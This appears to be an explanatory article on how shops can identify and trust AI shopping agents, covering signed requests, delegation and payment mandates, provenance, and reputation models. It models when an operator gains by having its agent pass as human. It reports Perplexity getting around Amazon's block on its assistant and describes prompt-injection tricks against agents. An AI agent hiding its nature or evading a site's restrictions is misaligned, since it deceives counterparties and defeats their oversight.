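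Anonymity has drawbacks for users too. In the example, B's honest users lose 440 good requests if the shop can't tell them from the criminals. *Private Again* also warns that anonymous buyers would find it hard to prove discrimination, since a court needs to compare how a seller treated people from different groups. It adds that the people most exposed to discrimination are the least able to afford an agent that protects them.

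One compromise, proposed in AI Frontiers, is to have a neutral third party hold the user's details and disclose them only through due process of law, after an agent has caused harm. This would help a bank that lost a large sum, but a shop that lost $120 would rarely find it worth going to court. The third party's store of personal data would also attract thieves.

### Anonymous credentials

In an April 2026 article, Cloudflare argues that a system for limiting access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three.

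- **Decentralised and anonymous.** This is the web's default. Anyone can visit without giving a name, and a visitor whom a site blocks can return under a new account.
- **Decentralised and accountable.** Visitors identify themselves, for instance by logging in through an account they have elsewhere, which reveals their activity to a third party.
- **Anonymous and accountable.** This probably requires someone to set rules and enforce them. Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that offers both to the same party.

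This is a rule of thumb that Cloudflare doesn't prove. The three properties also come in degrees. A customer can open an account at one shop under an invented name, without any central authority, and still have something to lose, such as a discount for regular buyers, if the shop closes the account.

Anonymous credentials are an attempt to get closer to all three. Such a credential lets its holder prove a fact, for example that they have passed a check, without revealing who they are. In the existing version, Privacy Pass, a visitor passes a test, and an issuer that trusts the result gives them a batch of digital tokens. The visitor hands one over when a site asks. The site can confirm that the token came from an issuer it accepts, but can't use it to link the visit to any other. Cloudflare's network handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for privacy services.

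Privacy Pass works poorly as a reputation system, though. If a visitor receives 100 tokens and misbehaves after using two, the issuer can't cancel the other 98. Sites also have no way to report that one issuer's tokens tend to come from bad visitors. This makes it hard for a careful new issuer to earn trust, as it is for a careful new operator.

Cloudflare is helping to develop newer designs that address some of this. One of them, Anonymous Credit Tokens, would let users prove that they have a good history with a service without revealing which users they are. Suppose a shop gives each new user three credits. Each order uses one credit, and the user gets two back if nothing has gone wrong by the end of the returns period. Honest users accumulate credits, while someone who only cheats runs out after three orders, and the shop never has to link orders to each other. Three harmful orders would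 still cost the shop 60, so it might start users with one credit and require more for expensive goods. It would also have to stop people from collecting the starting credits repeatedly.

The cryptography hides only the link between tokens. Network addresses, cookies, the timing of visits and delivery addresses can still identify a user. Anonymous credentials are therefore better suited to an agent that compares prices or reads articles than to one that has goods delivered. They would help even less at a bank, which has to know whose money it is moving.

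Cloudflare itself warns that sites may demand proof of more and more things. If sites accepted only tokens from devices with built-in proof of their origin, people with older devices would lose access. People without the right credential would then be penalized as a group. Cloudflare judges any new method by whether anyone, anywhere, could still build their own device or browser and use the web with it.

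In June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. The tokens would show that a visitor is a human or an authorised agent, and the group plans to submit the design for standardisation, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. Belshaw's *Anonymous credentials for the web (no, not those kind)* describes PACT as a design proposal that nobody can use yet. For now, a shop that wants a separate record for each user has to rely mainly on logins and wallets.

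## Proving which agent, operator and user an action came from

An operator's record is fair only if the actions in it came from that operator. Many agents identify themselves only by a name in each request, and any program can send the same name. In the earlier example, 5 of operator A's 500 requests were harmful, which is 1%. If impostors send 20 harmful requests under A's name, the shop counts 25 in 520, or 4.81%. This is above the shop's limit of 4.76%, so it refuses A.

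A digital signature lets the shop discard those 20. The operator creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signer held the private key and that nobody has changed the text since it was signed.

### One signed request, step by step

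Web Bot Auth applies digital signatures to web requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the draft that the IETF is considering as a standard. Under that draft, the agent's visit to the shoe shop works like this:

1. The operator publishes its public key in a list at a standard location on its own domain. It does this in advance, not for every visit.
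2. The user asks for shoes, and the agent prepares a request to the shop. It signs the shop's domain name and the location of the operator's key list, along with the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and a label for the protocol.
3. The shop reads the location and fetches the key list, unless it has a recent copy. It picks the key that matches the fingerprint.
4. The shop checks the signature and makes sure that the expiry time hasn't passed.
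5. The shop applies its own policy. It may accept the request, refuse it or limit how many it takes from this operator. If a request arrives without a signature, the shop can ask for one.

A company that handles the site's traffic, such as Cloudflare, usually checks the signatures for the shop (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*).

The minimum signature covers the shop's domain but not the page or the contents of an order. Until it expires, anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same shop, such as an order for ten pairs of shoes to another address. The agent can prevent this by also signing the page address, the type of request and a short code computed from the order's contents. Meunier and Major leave these optional, partly because most automated traffic only reads pages. They recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about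 a minute because it doesn't check whether a signature has already been used. A shop can reasonably accept the minimum from an agent browsing its pages, but should ask for the fuller signature before taking an order.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the operator's list signed those parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, so the signature doesn't prove that an AI is involved either.

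A signature lets the shop recognize an operator it has dealt with before and add each order to that operator's record. A new operator's signature is just as valid, but the operator has no record yet, so the shop still has to judge that operator by the base rate.

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* gives some idea of how much proof of identity helps an established operator. The researchers found 180 pages that refused their own program when it used the name of Anthropic's agent. When they asked Anthropic's real agent to fetch the same pages, it received 77% of them, was blocked on 2%, and declined to fetch another 14%. Most of the original refusals were therefore aimed at possible impostors. However, the real agent's proof was a network address from Anthropic's published list, not a signature, and sites already knew the company. An unknown operator that signs its requests can't expect the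 same result, though signing would save it from buying its own addresses.

### Showing that the user gave permission

The August version of Meunier and Major's draft forbids operators to tie a signing key to an individual person, so a Web Bot Auth signature can't show the shop whether the user wanted these shoes. A delegation credential can help, because it is a signed statement that a particular user has authorised a particular agent to do a limited task.

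South and colleagues designed such a credential in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extended OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. In the shoe example, their scheme has four steps:

1. The user logs in with an identity provider, such as an email company, which issues a signed token stating who the user is.
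2. The agent receives its own token, which describes the agent and its limits.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do and until when, for example buy one pair of running shoes for under $120 by Friday.
4. The agent shows the tokens to the shop. The shop checks that they are genuine and belong together, that the permission is still in force, and that the order falls within it.

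People usually give agents instructions in ordinary language, which a shop's software can't check reliably. South and colleagues therefore propose translating the instructions into precise access rules that people can inspect. The translation is easy for a price limit but harder for an instruction like "nothing too flashy".

If all the checks pass, the shop knows that the holder of the user's account permitted this kind of purchase, but not that the agent chose well. If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into buying a poor pair of shoes for $119, the order still falls within the permission. The proof also depends on the user's login being secure, since a criminal who takes over the account can issue a valid delegation.

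*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for senior managers, recommends three checks on every request with serious consequences. The service checks the operator's signature, then checks that the user's permission covers this exact action, and then applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the user before anything irreversible. After the action, the service sends the user a receipt so that they can challenge the action. Of the three checks, only the service's own limits still work when an agent operates the user's own browser and arrives with no credentials.

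### Paying through an agent

Payment companies have a strong reason to record what the user agreed to, because somebody has to bear the loss when a customer disputes a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records it in signed statements called mandates. In the version that Google published in September 2025, there are three:

| Mandate | Who signs it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | The user, before the agent shops alone | The limits, such as size 42, under $120, by Friday |
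| Cart mandate | The shop, and the user if present | The exact items and price |
| Payment mandate | The user | The payment details, and for the bank and card network, that an agent took part and whether the user was present |

If the user is present, the agent finds the shoes and the shop signs a cart, committing to the item and price. The user then reviews and signs the cart on their own device. The agent sends the payment mandate with the transaction, and the bank decides whether to approve the transaction. If the user is away, the intent mandate authorizes the agent to complete the purchase when an offer meets the mandate's conditions.

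The mandates help people decide whose record should suffer when the wrong shoes arrive. Suppose the user wanted size 42 and received size 43. If the user signed a cart that listed size 43, the user approved the mistake, although the agent may have made it. If the intent mandate specified 42 and the agent bought 43 while the user was away, the agent or its operator is at fault. If both the mandate and the cart specified 42, the shop packed the wrong box. But if the intent mandate doesn't mention a size, the signatures can't show who was at fault.

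Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol puts more emphasis on identifying the agent and its customer. According to Akamai, another company that handles traffic for websites, it uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth and gives the merchant the user's identity and payment information in signed tokens. The merchant can then recognise a returning customer even when it has never seen the agent before. But the merchant can't tell from the customer's identity whether the agent understood the customer correctly.

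### Work that outlives the request

Provenance is a checkable record of which agent, operator and user something came from. A shop deals with an order once, but code, posts and documents stay in use for years and pass between many people, so their record has to stay attached to them or be kept where later readers can find it.

Most software projects keep their code in Git, which stores each change with an author's name, but anyone can enter any name. A developer or an agent can also sign a change, and the signature covers the code, the description and a reference to the earlier history. Some coding agents only add a line naming themselves as co-author, which the person submitting the work can delete. Signatures can also be lost when maintainers accept a contribution, because they often combine several changes into a new one that doesn't carry the contributor's signatures.

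A group of technology and media companies maintains a standard called C2PA for pictures, video and documents. It lets the program that makes or edits a file attach a signed record of what it did, with a code computed from the file's contents. If somebody alters the file afterwards, the code no longer matches. But the record is lost when someone takes a screenshot or copies the words of a post into a new one, and many websites remove embedded records from uploaded files.

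A valid provenance record shows that the holder of a particular key attached certain statements to this exact work. The statements may still be false, and the work may be bad. A missing record isn't evidence that a human made the work, since anyone can remove the record.

Lost records can also bias an agent's reputation. Suppose an agent writes 100 code changes, of which 2 are harmful. If developers submit half of the good ones under their own names, the agent's visible record is 2 harmful changes in 51, or 3.9%, almost twice its true rate. The bot whose stalled deletion was later merged by maintainers under a human's name also got no credit for it. An operator could create the opposite bias by removing the record from work it suspects is poor. Maintainers can limit both problems by noting the agent and operator in the project's own log when they accept a change, but they depend on contributors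 to tell the truth.

### How signing fails

A thief who steals an operator's private key can send requests that pass every check, and shops will count the harm against the operator. Signs of theft may include requests from networks the operator doesn't use, or disputed orders that don't appear in its own logs. The operator should remove the stolen key from its published list at once, but Meunier and Major's August draft provides no way to tell sites that a key is no longer valid. Each site keeps accepting the key until its stored copy of the list expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in their example. They describe short expiry times on signatures as the only faster remedy. These stop someone who has only copied a signature, but a thief with the key can make new ones, so the operator should also warn its most important counterparties directly.

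An attacker can also exploit a careless check without stealing anything. Suppose a shop stores keys without noting whose list each one came from. The attacker publishes a key on its own domain and visits the shop, which stores the key. On the next visit, the attacker signs with that key but gives A's domain as its identity. The shop finds the key among those it has stored, confirms the signature and blames A for whatever the attacker does next. A can't discover this by watching its own key list, because the shop never fetches it. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to store each key together with the location it came from.

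Signatures also can't distinguish an operator's customers if the operator signs all their requests with the same key. Amazon's AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs browser traffic with one key of its own, although Rijo reports that Amazon plans keys for individual customers. Suppose 20 customers of a service like this each send the shop 100 requests. Nineteen of them send one harmful request each, and the other sends 80. The shop sees 99 harmful requests in 2,000, or 4.95%, and refuses everyone. If each customer had its own key, the shop could refuse only the bad one and earn a net 1,501 times the profit on a good order from the other 19.

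The usual sign of a shared key is conduct that varies widely under one signature. The draft already allows a solution: a request can carry one signature from the service and another from its customer. Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on the company's Browser Rendering service, which many customers use, but it signs its requests differently so that sites can tell it apart from the service's other traffic.

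Signatures also achieve nothing if the site doesn't check them. Browserbase, which runs browsers for other companies' agents, compares a signed identity to a passport and concedes that its usefulness depends on how many parties accept it. DataDome's *agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026) describes a test in which the company visited about 700,000 sites under a false name resembling that of ChatGPT's agent, and 79.7% let the visitor in without a challenge. DataDome, which sells bot detection products, concludes that most websites can't tell a real agent from an impostor. The test doesn't establish that, because a site may not mind who reads its public pages, although the same result at checkout would be more worrying.

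An operator can test whether a shop checks signatures by sending one request with a valid signature and another with an expired one. If the shop treats them the same, signing probably doesn't affect the agent's access there.

### Who decides which signatures count

Any shop can check a signature, but it then has to decide whether to trust the operator. Most shops don't have time to look into hundreds of operators, so they are likely to rely on somebody else's list.

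Cloudflare introduced its signed-agent programme in August 2025. To qualify, an agent must take instructions from individual users and follow Cloudflare's policy, and its platform must sign its requests. Operators apply through a form on Cloudflare's website. The first agents on the list were ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block), Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare publishes the list with each agent's traffic patterns. Being on the list doesn't make an agent appear human. Cloudflare's own Browser Rendering signs its requests and still always gets a bot score of 1, which means the traffic is certainly automated.

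Critics object to the control this gives one company. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that the programme is useful to Cloudflare's customers, but calls it "centralized and curated." Operators must apply, comply with the policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes them if their traffic drops off. The volume rule is particularly hard on newcomers, because an agent may need to be on the list before sites will let it build up traffic.

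The objection matters more because of Cloudflare's size. Cloudflare and Akamai together handle traffic for 49% of the sites studied in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* and account for 75% of the refusals. Cloudflare also has a conflict of interest, since its own Browser Rendering competes with Browserbase and Anchor Browser, and Cloudflare decides whether all three are on its list.

Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* addresses the critics' general complaint, though not as a direct reply to them. It argues that Web Bot Auth and the related standards are open to everyone, that site owners choose their own identity providers and partners, and that Cloudflare is "one option, not the whole stack." This is true of the protocol, since a shop can fetch keys without Cloudflare's help and Cloudflare has published a format in which anybody can maintain a list of operators. But the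 paper doesn't answer the complaint about minimum traffic, and an open protocol does little to help an operator if most shops leave Cloudflare's settings unchanged. A shop that wants to be fair to newcomers can keep its own short list of operators whose signatures it has checked and whose orders have gone well.

The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (July 2026) acknowledges that identifying every bot lets a site monitor each one closely and block those that misbehave, but warns that it could harm the open web. It proposes letting bots authenticate themselves anonymously, much as Privacy Pass does for people. A site could then no longer check the operator's record, which is the main protection a signature gives a well-behaved agent against being distrusted for other agents' misconduct.

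### Standards and adoption by December 2026

Web Bot Auth came into use well before it had any official status. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, building on a February 2024 general standard for signing web requests. The IETF approved a working group in October 2025, but the group didn't adopt the protocol as a draft until 1 September 2026. Details are still changing. Meunier and Major's August version only recommended that agents state where to find their keys, but their September version requires it.

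In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identifying and authorising AI agents and asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. The paper focuses on agents that organisations use themselves and on applying existing standards such as OAuth. This could eventually make delegation credentials more common, but it doesn't give a shop a rule for handling outside agents.

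Large operators have started to sign requests, but often only some of them. Google calls its signing experimental, signs only some requests and advises sites to keep checking network addresses by default. Meta appears to have begun around 12 October 2026, without an announcement. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed signatures on requests from Muse, which had not previously identified itself, and from one of Meta's crawlers. Segura said the number of signed requests was growing but still relatively small, and gave no percentage.

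In February 2026, DataDome reported that 80% of AI agents don't identify themselves properly and rely on names that are easy to fake. The other 20% include agents that use published network addresses, so fewer than one in five may have been signing. These figures count agents rather than traffic, and they predate Meta's signatures. *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme can't deal with agents that don't identify themselves at all.

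Because so few requests are signed, how sites treat unsigned ones matters a great deal. Loosemore's rule for requests with serious consequences is "No signature, no entry." In their August draft, Meunier and Major take almost the opposite view. They argue that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender, and that their protocol gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. Loosemore's rule can't apply everywhere, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. The shop can apply it at an entrance meant only for agents, such as a separate ordering service, but on its ordinary website it would turn away nearly all its human customers.

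## When an honest agent gains by not declaring itself

A signature lets a shop recognise an operator it trusts, but it also reveals that the visitor is an agent, which exposes it to the group penalty. An operator with a clean record may therefore do better if its agent doesn't declare itself and the shop takes it for a human customer.

### The choice in numbers

Suppose access to a shop is worth 10 to an operator. If its agent doesn't declare itself, there is a 20% chance that the shop catches it. The shop then turns the agent away and imposes a further loss of 5, for example by closing the account. On average, not declaring is worth

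0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

Declaring and keeping quiet are both worth 7 when the shop accepts 70% of declared agents. Below that rate, the operator does better by keeping quiet; at 40%, for example, declaring is worth only 4. Above it, declaring is the better choice, and at 80% it is worth 8.

In general, write V for the value of access, q for the chance of being caught, F for the further loss and a for the share of declared agents that the shop accepts. Declaring is worth aV and not declaring (1 − q)V − qF, so an operator should declare if

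a > 1 − q(1 + F/V).

Two measurements from 2026 give a rough idea of *a*. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* reports that about four in five sites admitted a declared agent. *If you block an AI agent* (Ginzburg, 2026) describes a scan of more than 1,500 organisations, 26% of which blocked agents that declared themselves. Ginzburg runs a company that builds agents and so has an interest in showing that sites treat them badly. At acceptance rates of 80% and 74%, declaring would be worth 8 and 7.4, slightly more than hiding.

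But those averages are too reassuring. Ginzburg's agents read only public pages and never signed in, and a site may be much stricter about purchases. An operator can also learn which sites refuse agents. At a site that refuses every declared agent, declaring is worth nothing and hiding is still worth 7, even if most other sites accept declared agents.

The calculation also treats each visit separately. Suppose the shop permanently bans an operator the first time it catches one of the operator's agents hiding. Over n visits, hiding is worth 35 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), which never exceeds 35, while declaring at an acceptance rate of 40% is worth 4n. Hiding is still worth more over six visits (25.8 against 24), but declaring overtakes it at the seventh. An operator that expects to come back every week therefore has a reason to declare even to a fairly suspicious shop, though not to one that refuses all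 agents.

### How hiding makes agents look worse

When good agents stop declaring themselves, the shop loses evidence about them. Suppose undeclared agents place 1,000 orders, of which 20 are harmful. The shop investigates disputed payments closely, so it learns that 16 of the 20 harmful orders came from agents. It learns this about only 196 of the 980 good orders, the same 20% as before, and attributes the other 784 to people. In its records, 16 of 212 agent orders are harmful, or 7.5%, when the true rate is 2%. Because 7.5% is above the shop's limit of 4.76%, it refuses agents that it should accept.

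When the shop catches a hidden agent, it can't easily tell whether the operator hid to avoid the group penalty or to commit fraud, so it may treat concealment itself as a bad sign. If it responds by lowering its acceptance rate for declared agents from 80% to 60%, operators that used to declare now gain by hiding, and the shop sees even fewer good agents.

Whether the declared group gets worse depends on who leaves it first. A well-known operator that would lose 20 if caught undeclared should declare as long as the shop accepts at least 40% of declared agents. An operator with no reputation to lose should declare only if the shop accepts at least 80%. If the operators with the least to lose are also the most careless, the declared group improves when they leave. But honest newcomers also have little to lose, and the shop can't learn that they are honest if they don't declare.

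### What disclosure costs in experiments

Even people lose trust when they admit to using AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which more than 5,000 participants judged people who did or didn't disclose using AI in their work. Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results: trust fell by 16% among students judging a professor who used AI for grading, by 18% among investors judging a firm whose advertisement disclosed AI use, and by 20% among clients judging a graphic designer. Softer wording, such as a note that a human had checked the work, didn't prevent the drop.

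Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use. This supports treating the loss from being caught as separate from the loss from declaring, although a fall in trust isn't the same as a refused order.

A follow-up suggests that only part of this penalty applies to agents. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust* (2026), attribute the loss of trust to impressions that the person is departing from normal practice, less committed to the job and less authentic. A shop has little reason to care whether its customer put effort into choosing shoes, but a software maintainer may well care whether a contributor understood the code. Schilke and Reimann also warn that the penalty encourages concealment and falls on those who follow disclosure rules, even when their work is just as good.

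How much an agent discloses may matter too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), readers trusted news articles less and subscribed less often after seeing a detailed account of how AI had helped write the articles. With a one-line notice, trust and subscription rates were about the same as with no notice, but readers checked sources more often. A counterparty might likewise check a declared agent more, even if it trusts the agent no less.

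Experiments in which people deal with the AI directly give mixed results. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in which revealing that a player was a bot made people cooperate less with it, although the bot cooperated. Players labelled as AI also earned less in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. But in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people's contributions to a group depended on how the group behaved, not on whether a teammate was labelled as AI. The players got only anonymous feedback on the group as a whole, so, unlike a shop deciding on one order, they couldn't single out the AI.

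*Choose Your Agent* (2026) tested AI help in negotiations without telling the other players that AI was involved. It warns that the benefits it measured might disappear if those players knew and became defensive. Results from tests like this may therefore not hold for an operator that declares its agent.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The best-known dispute over agents declaring themselves concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose built-in assistant can shop in the user's own Amazon account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet would therefore have lost the access it needed to buy anything if it had declared itself. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would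 have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

Amazon set out its case in a letter of 31 October 2025 by its lawyer, Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*. According to Kaba, Amazon detected the assistant in August 2025, asked Perplexity to identify it and, when Perplexity refused, restricted its access. Perplexity released a version that got around the restriction within 24 hours. Kaba gives three main reasons why agents must identify themselves:

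- Amazon needs to monitor agents and restrict those that harm customers.
- Researchers had shown that attackers could trick Comet into giving away private data.
- The assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, which would damage customers' trust in Amazon.

Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

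Perplexity replied in a post that an AI assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" because it acts with the user's credentials, permissions and rights. It said in the same post that businesses may not discriminate between users according to the AI they choose (quoted in Shopifreaks, *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser*). It also accused Amazon of wanting to protect its advertising (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

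Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that many browsers avoid labels that would set them apart, because sites have often given some browsers worse service. It also warns that if a site's terms could dictate how a customer's software behaves, the site could use the same power against ad blockers.

Amazon's security argument is the most convincing of its three. If a fault makes one agent dangerous, a shop that can't recognise that agent has to let it continue or put every customer through extra checks. The complaint about missed offers is weaker, since a customer who dislikes the agent's choices can stop using it. Perplexity is right that Amazon would have refused the agent if it had declared itself. But if a shop can't distinguish the agent from the customer, the agent's mistakes count against the customer, and Perplexity earns no credit when the agent does well.

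The courts have not decided whether an agent must identify itself. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts during the case, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, soon suspended the order and overturned it on 4 August. As McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges held that the assistant is a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. They limited this holding to the hacking laws, left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and added that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

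On 10 September, the court refused to reconsider (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). That is the latest reported step as of December 2026. The order against Comet is no longer in force, but Perplexity could still lose over Amazon's terms.

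### Amazon and Muse

Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, Meta's personal agent. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026 without waiting for a court. Constantin reports that Amazon objected because Meta never told it Muse would use the store, Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also alleged that Muse copied account data and bypassed Amazon's personalised recommendations.

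When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see users' passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage. Meta didn't answer reporters' questions about the block. In October, Muse began to sign some of its requests. If it also signed its requests to Amazon, that would meet Amazon's objection about identity, but none of Amazon's other objections.

The block also shows why 20% is too low an estimate of a large operator's chance of being caught. A shop may miss most of a popular agent's visits, but the agent makes so many that the shop will almost certainly detect some. The operator must therefore expect all its users to be blocked.

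### Changing the choice

The remedies work on different parts of the calculation. In the example, the operator starts with a shop that accepts 40% of declared agents.

| Change | Value of declaring | Value of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 |
| The shop accepts 80% of declared agents | 8 | 7 |
| The shop catches 45% of undeclared agents instead of 20% | 4 | 3.25 |
| An agent that the shop catches loses a further 25 instead of 5 | 4 | 3 |
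| The shop accepts 60%, and an agent it catches loses a further 15 | 6 | 5 |

Each of the four changes leads the honest operator to declare, but only the first leaves it better off than before. Tougher detection and penalties make hiding worse, so the operator declares and gets 4 instead of 7. If the shop refuses every declared agent, a penalty of more than 40 leads the operator to stay away rather than declare.

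Penalties also affect people whom the shop mistakes for agents. Suppose a shop has 100,000 human visitors and 1,000 undeclared agents, and its detector flags 1% of the people and 20% of the agents. The shop then penalises 1,000 people and 200 agents. A more sensitive detector would flag more agents but probably also more people. Shops should therefore reserve severe penalties for cases they have confirmed by other means, such as the operator's own admission.

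Better access has a different weakness, because bad agents can declare themselves too. The shop can respond by checking the agents that declare. With the earlier check, which passes 95% of good actions and 20% of harmful ones, declaring is worth 9.5 to an honest operator and 2 to a criminal with the same stakes, so only the honest operator declares. The shop still has to find the criminal among its undeclared visitors, but it no longer has to treat the declared agents as suspects.

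Few sites offer such a route. In Ginzburg's scan, 94% couldn't accept a direct connection from an agent, and only 1% let customers approve an agent for a limited task and withdraw that approval later. Ginzburg argues that current defences "filter for honesty rather than for risk", because they stop agents that announce themselves and miss those that log in with a customer's password. Ginzburg proposes that sites publish machine-readable rules for what they accept from agents, and enforce them.

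Existing laws don't clearly require an agent to declare itself to a website. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. California's bot law forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. Such rules could cover an agent that chats with a shop's staff. They apply less clearly to an agent that fills in an order form, because shops often accept orders without anyone reading them first.

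A broader legal duty to declare would put law-abiding agents in the declared group and give shops better evidence about them. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) suggests that mandatory disclosure of AI use can work if strict enforcement makes exposure likely. But criminals would ignore the duty, and honest operators would bear the full group penalty until shops revised their opinion of declared agents.

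For now, the duty to declare comes mainly from each site's terms, which often bind the user more clearly than the operator. Amazon's message to people using Muse cited conditions "to which our customers have agreed." Eric Goldman, who publishes the blog on which McCarthy's article appeared, worries that such terms could expose people to legal risk unless they check the rules of every site they visit. The terms also weaken the incentive to declare, because the operator decides whether its agent declares itself, but the user bears most of the loss if the shop closes the user's account. An operator that bears none of the loss does better to hide its agent unless the shop accepts at least 80% of declared agents, compared with 70% when the operator bears the whole loss. The 80% threshold also applies to an operator that can easily drop its name and return under another.

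## Making an identity costly to abandon

Suppose the shop refuses operator B after its 55 harmful requests, and the same company returns as operator C. The shop has no record on C and treats it like any other newcomer, so the company has lost very little by misbehaving. Dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing. Signatures don't prevent it, since C can sign too. A record deters misconduct only if the operator would lose something it values by abandoning that record.

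### Why honest newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation can survive when new names are free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see a player's history under its current name. Each period, some players leave and an equal number of newcomers arrive.

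If nobody could change names, punishing whoever cheated in the previous period would be enough to sustain cooperation. If players can change names freely, a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick show that most cooperation survives anyway if newcomers cooperate with established players who sometimes cheat them. Established players then protect their reputations, because under a new name they would have to go through this treatment again.

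If a tenth of the players leave in each period, a player stays for ten periods on average, and established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. A newcomer then earns slightly less than 0 on average in its first period, instead of 1. It recovers about half of this loss by collecting dues from later newcomers, so it earns about 9.5 over its whole stay instead of 10.

Distrusting newcomers only after an established player has cheated would still leave them under suspicion nearly all the time, because in a large population somebody cheats or makes a mistake in almost every period. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than dues. Honest newcomers therefore bear a group penalty that better information about past conduct can't remove, because they have none.

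### When honesty pays

An established agent that is tempted to cheat compares two futures. If it stays honest, it earns H in every coming period. If it cheats, it gains G on top of this period's income, but forfeits any deposit D and pays C to enter again. It then earns only N per period for the k periods it takes to rebuild a record, and H after that. The two futures are the same from then on, so only the k periods of lower income count. If δ is the value today of 1 earned next period, the agent does at least as well by staying honest when

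G ≤ (H − N)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) + C + D.

For example, an agent might earn 10 per period when established and 2 when new, and gain 50 from a betrayal, where the discount factor δ is 0.95 and entry is free.

| Periods of rebuilding | Income lost | Smallest deposit that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.7 | 28.3 |
| 8 | 51.2 | None |
| 12 | 69.9 | None |

Even if the agent could never rebuild its record, it would lose only 152, so the threat of losing its reputation could not deter a betrayal worth 200. The counterparty would need a deposit of at least 48 or some other leverage over the operator.

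These figures apply when counterparties trace every betrayal. If they trace only half, the expected loss from twelve periods of rebuilding is 34.9. That is too little to deter betrayal, so the agent would also have to put up a deposit of 30.1.

An operator planning to cheat can also build up a second identity while the first is still trusted, which leaves little or no trust to rebuild after the betrayal. Buying an established name from somebody else has the same effect, so a cheat never has to lose more than the price of a good record. But trade in names can also encourage good behavior. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which owners behave well until they leave, because they hope to sell their names.

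### A better reputation makes a bigger theft possible

So far the betrayal has been worth a fixed 50, but an agent with a better reputation can steal more because customers entrust it with more money. Gatta and colleagues include this effect in their model of markets for AI agents. An agent's reputation level moves towards the ratings of its recent work, and its maturity depends on how much business it has been doing. Both run from 0 to 1, and in the numerical examples, the agent's volume of business, as a fraction of the maximum, is the square root of their product. An agent with a level of 0.9 handles 30% of the maximum volume if its maturity is 0.1, and 90% if its maturity is 0.9.

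In each period, the agent chooses between honest work and a one-shot deviation. Honest work earns a fee on the volume, minus the cost of effort, and more effort brings better ratings later. A deviation takes a much larger share of the volume once. The agent then forfeits its deposit, pays to re-enter, and either starts again with an almost empty record or continues under its damaged name.

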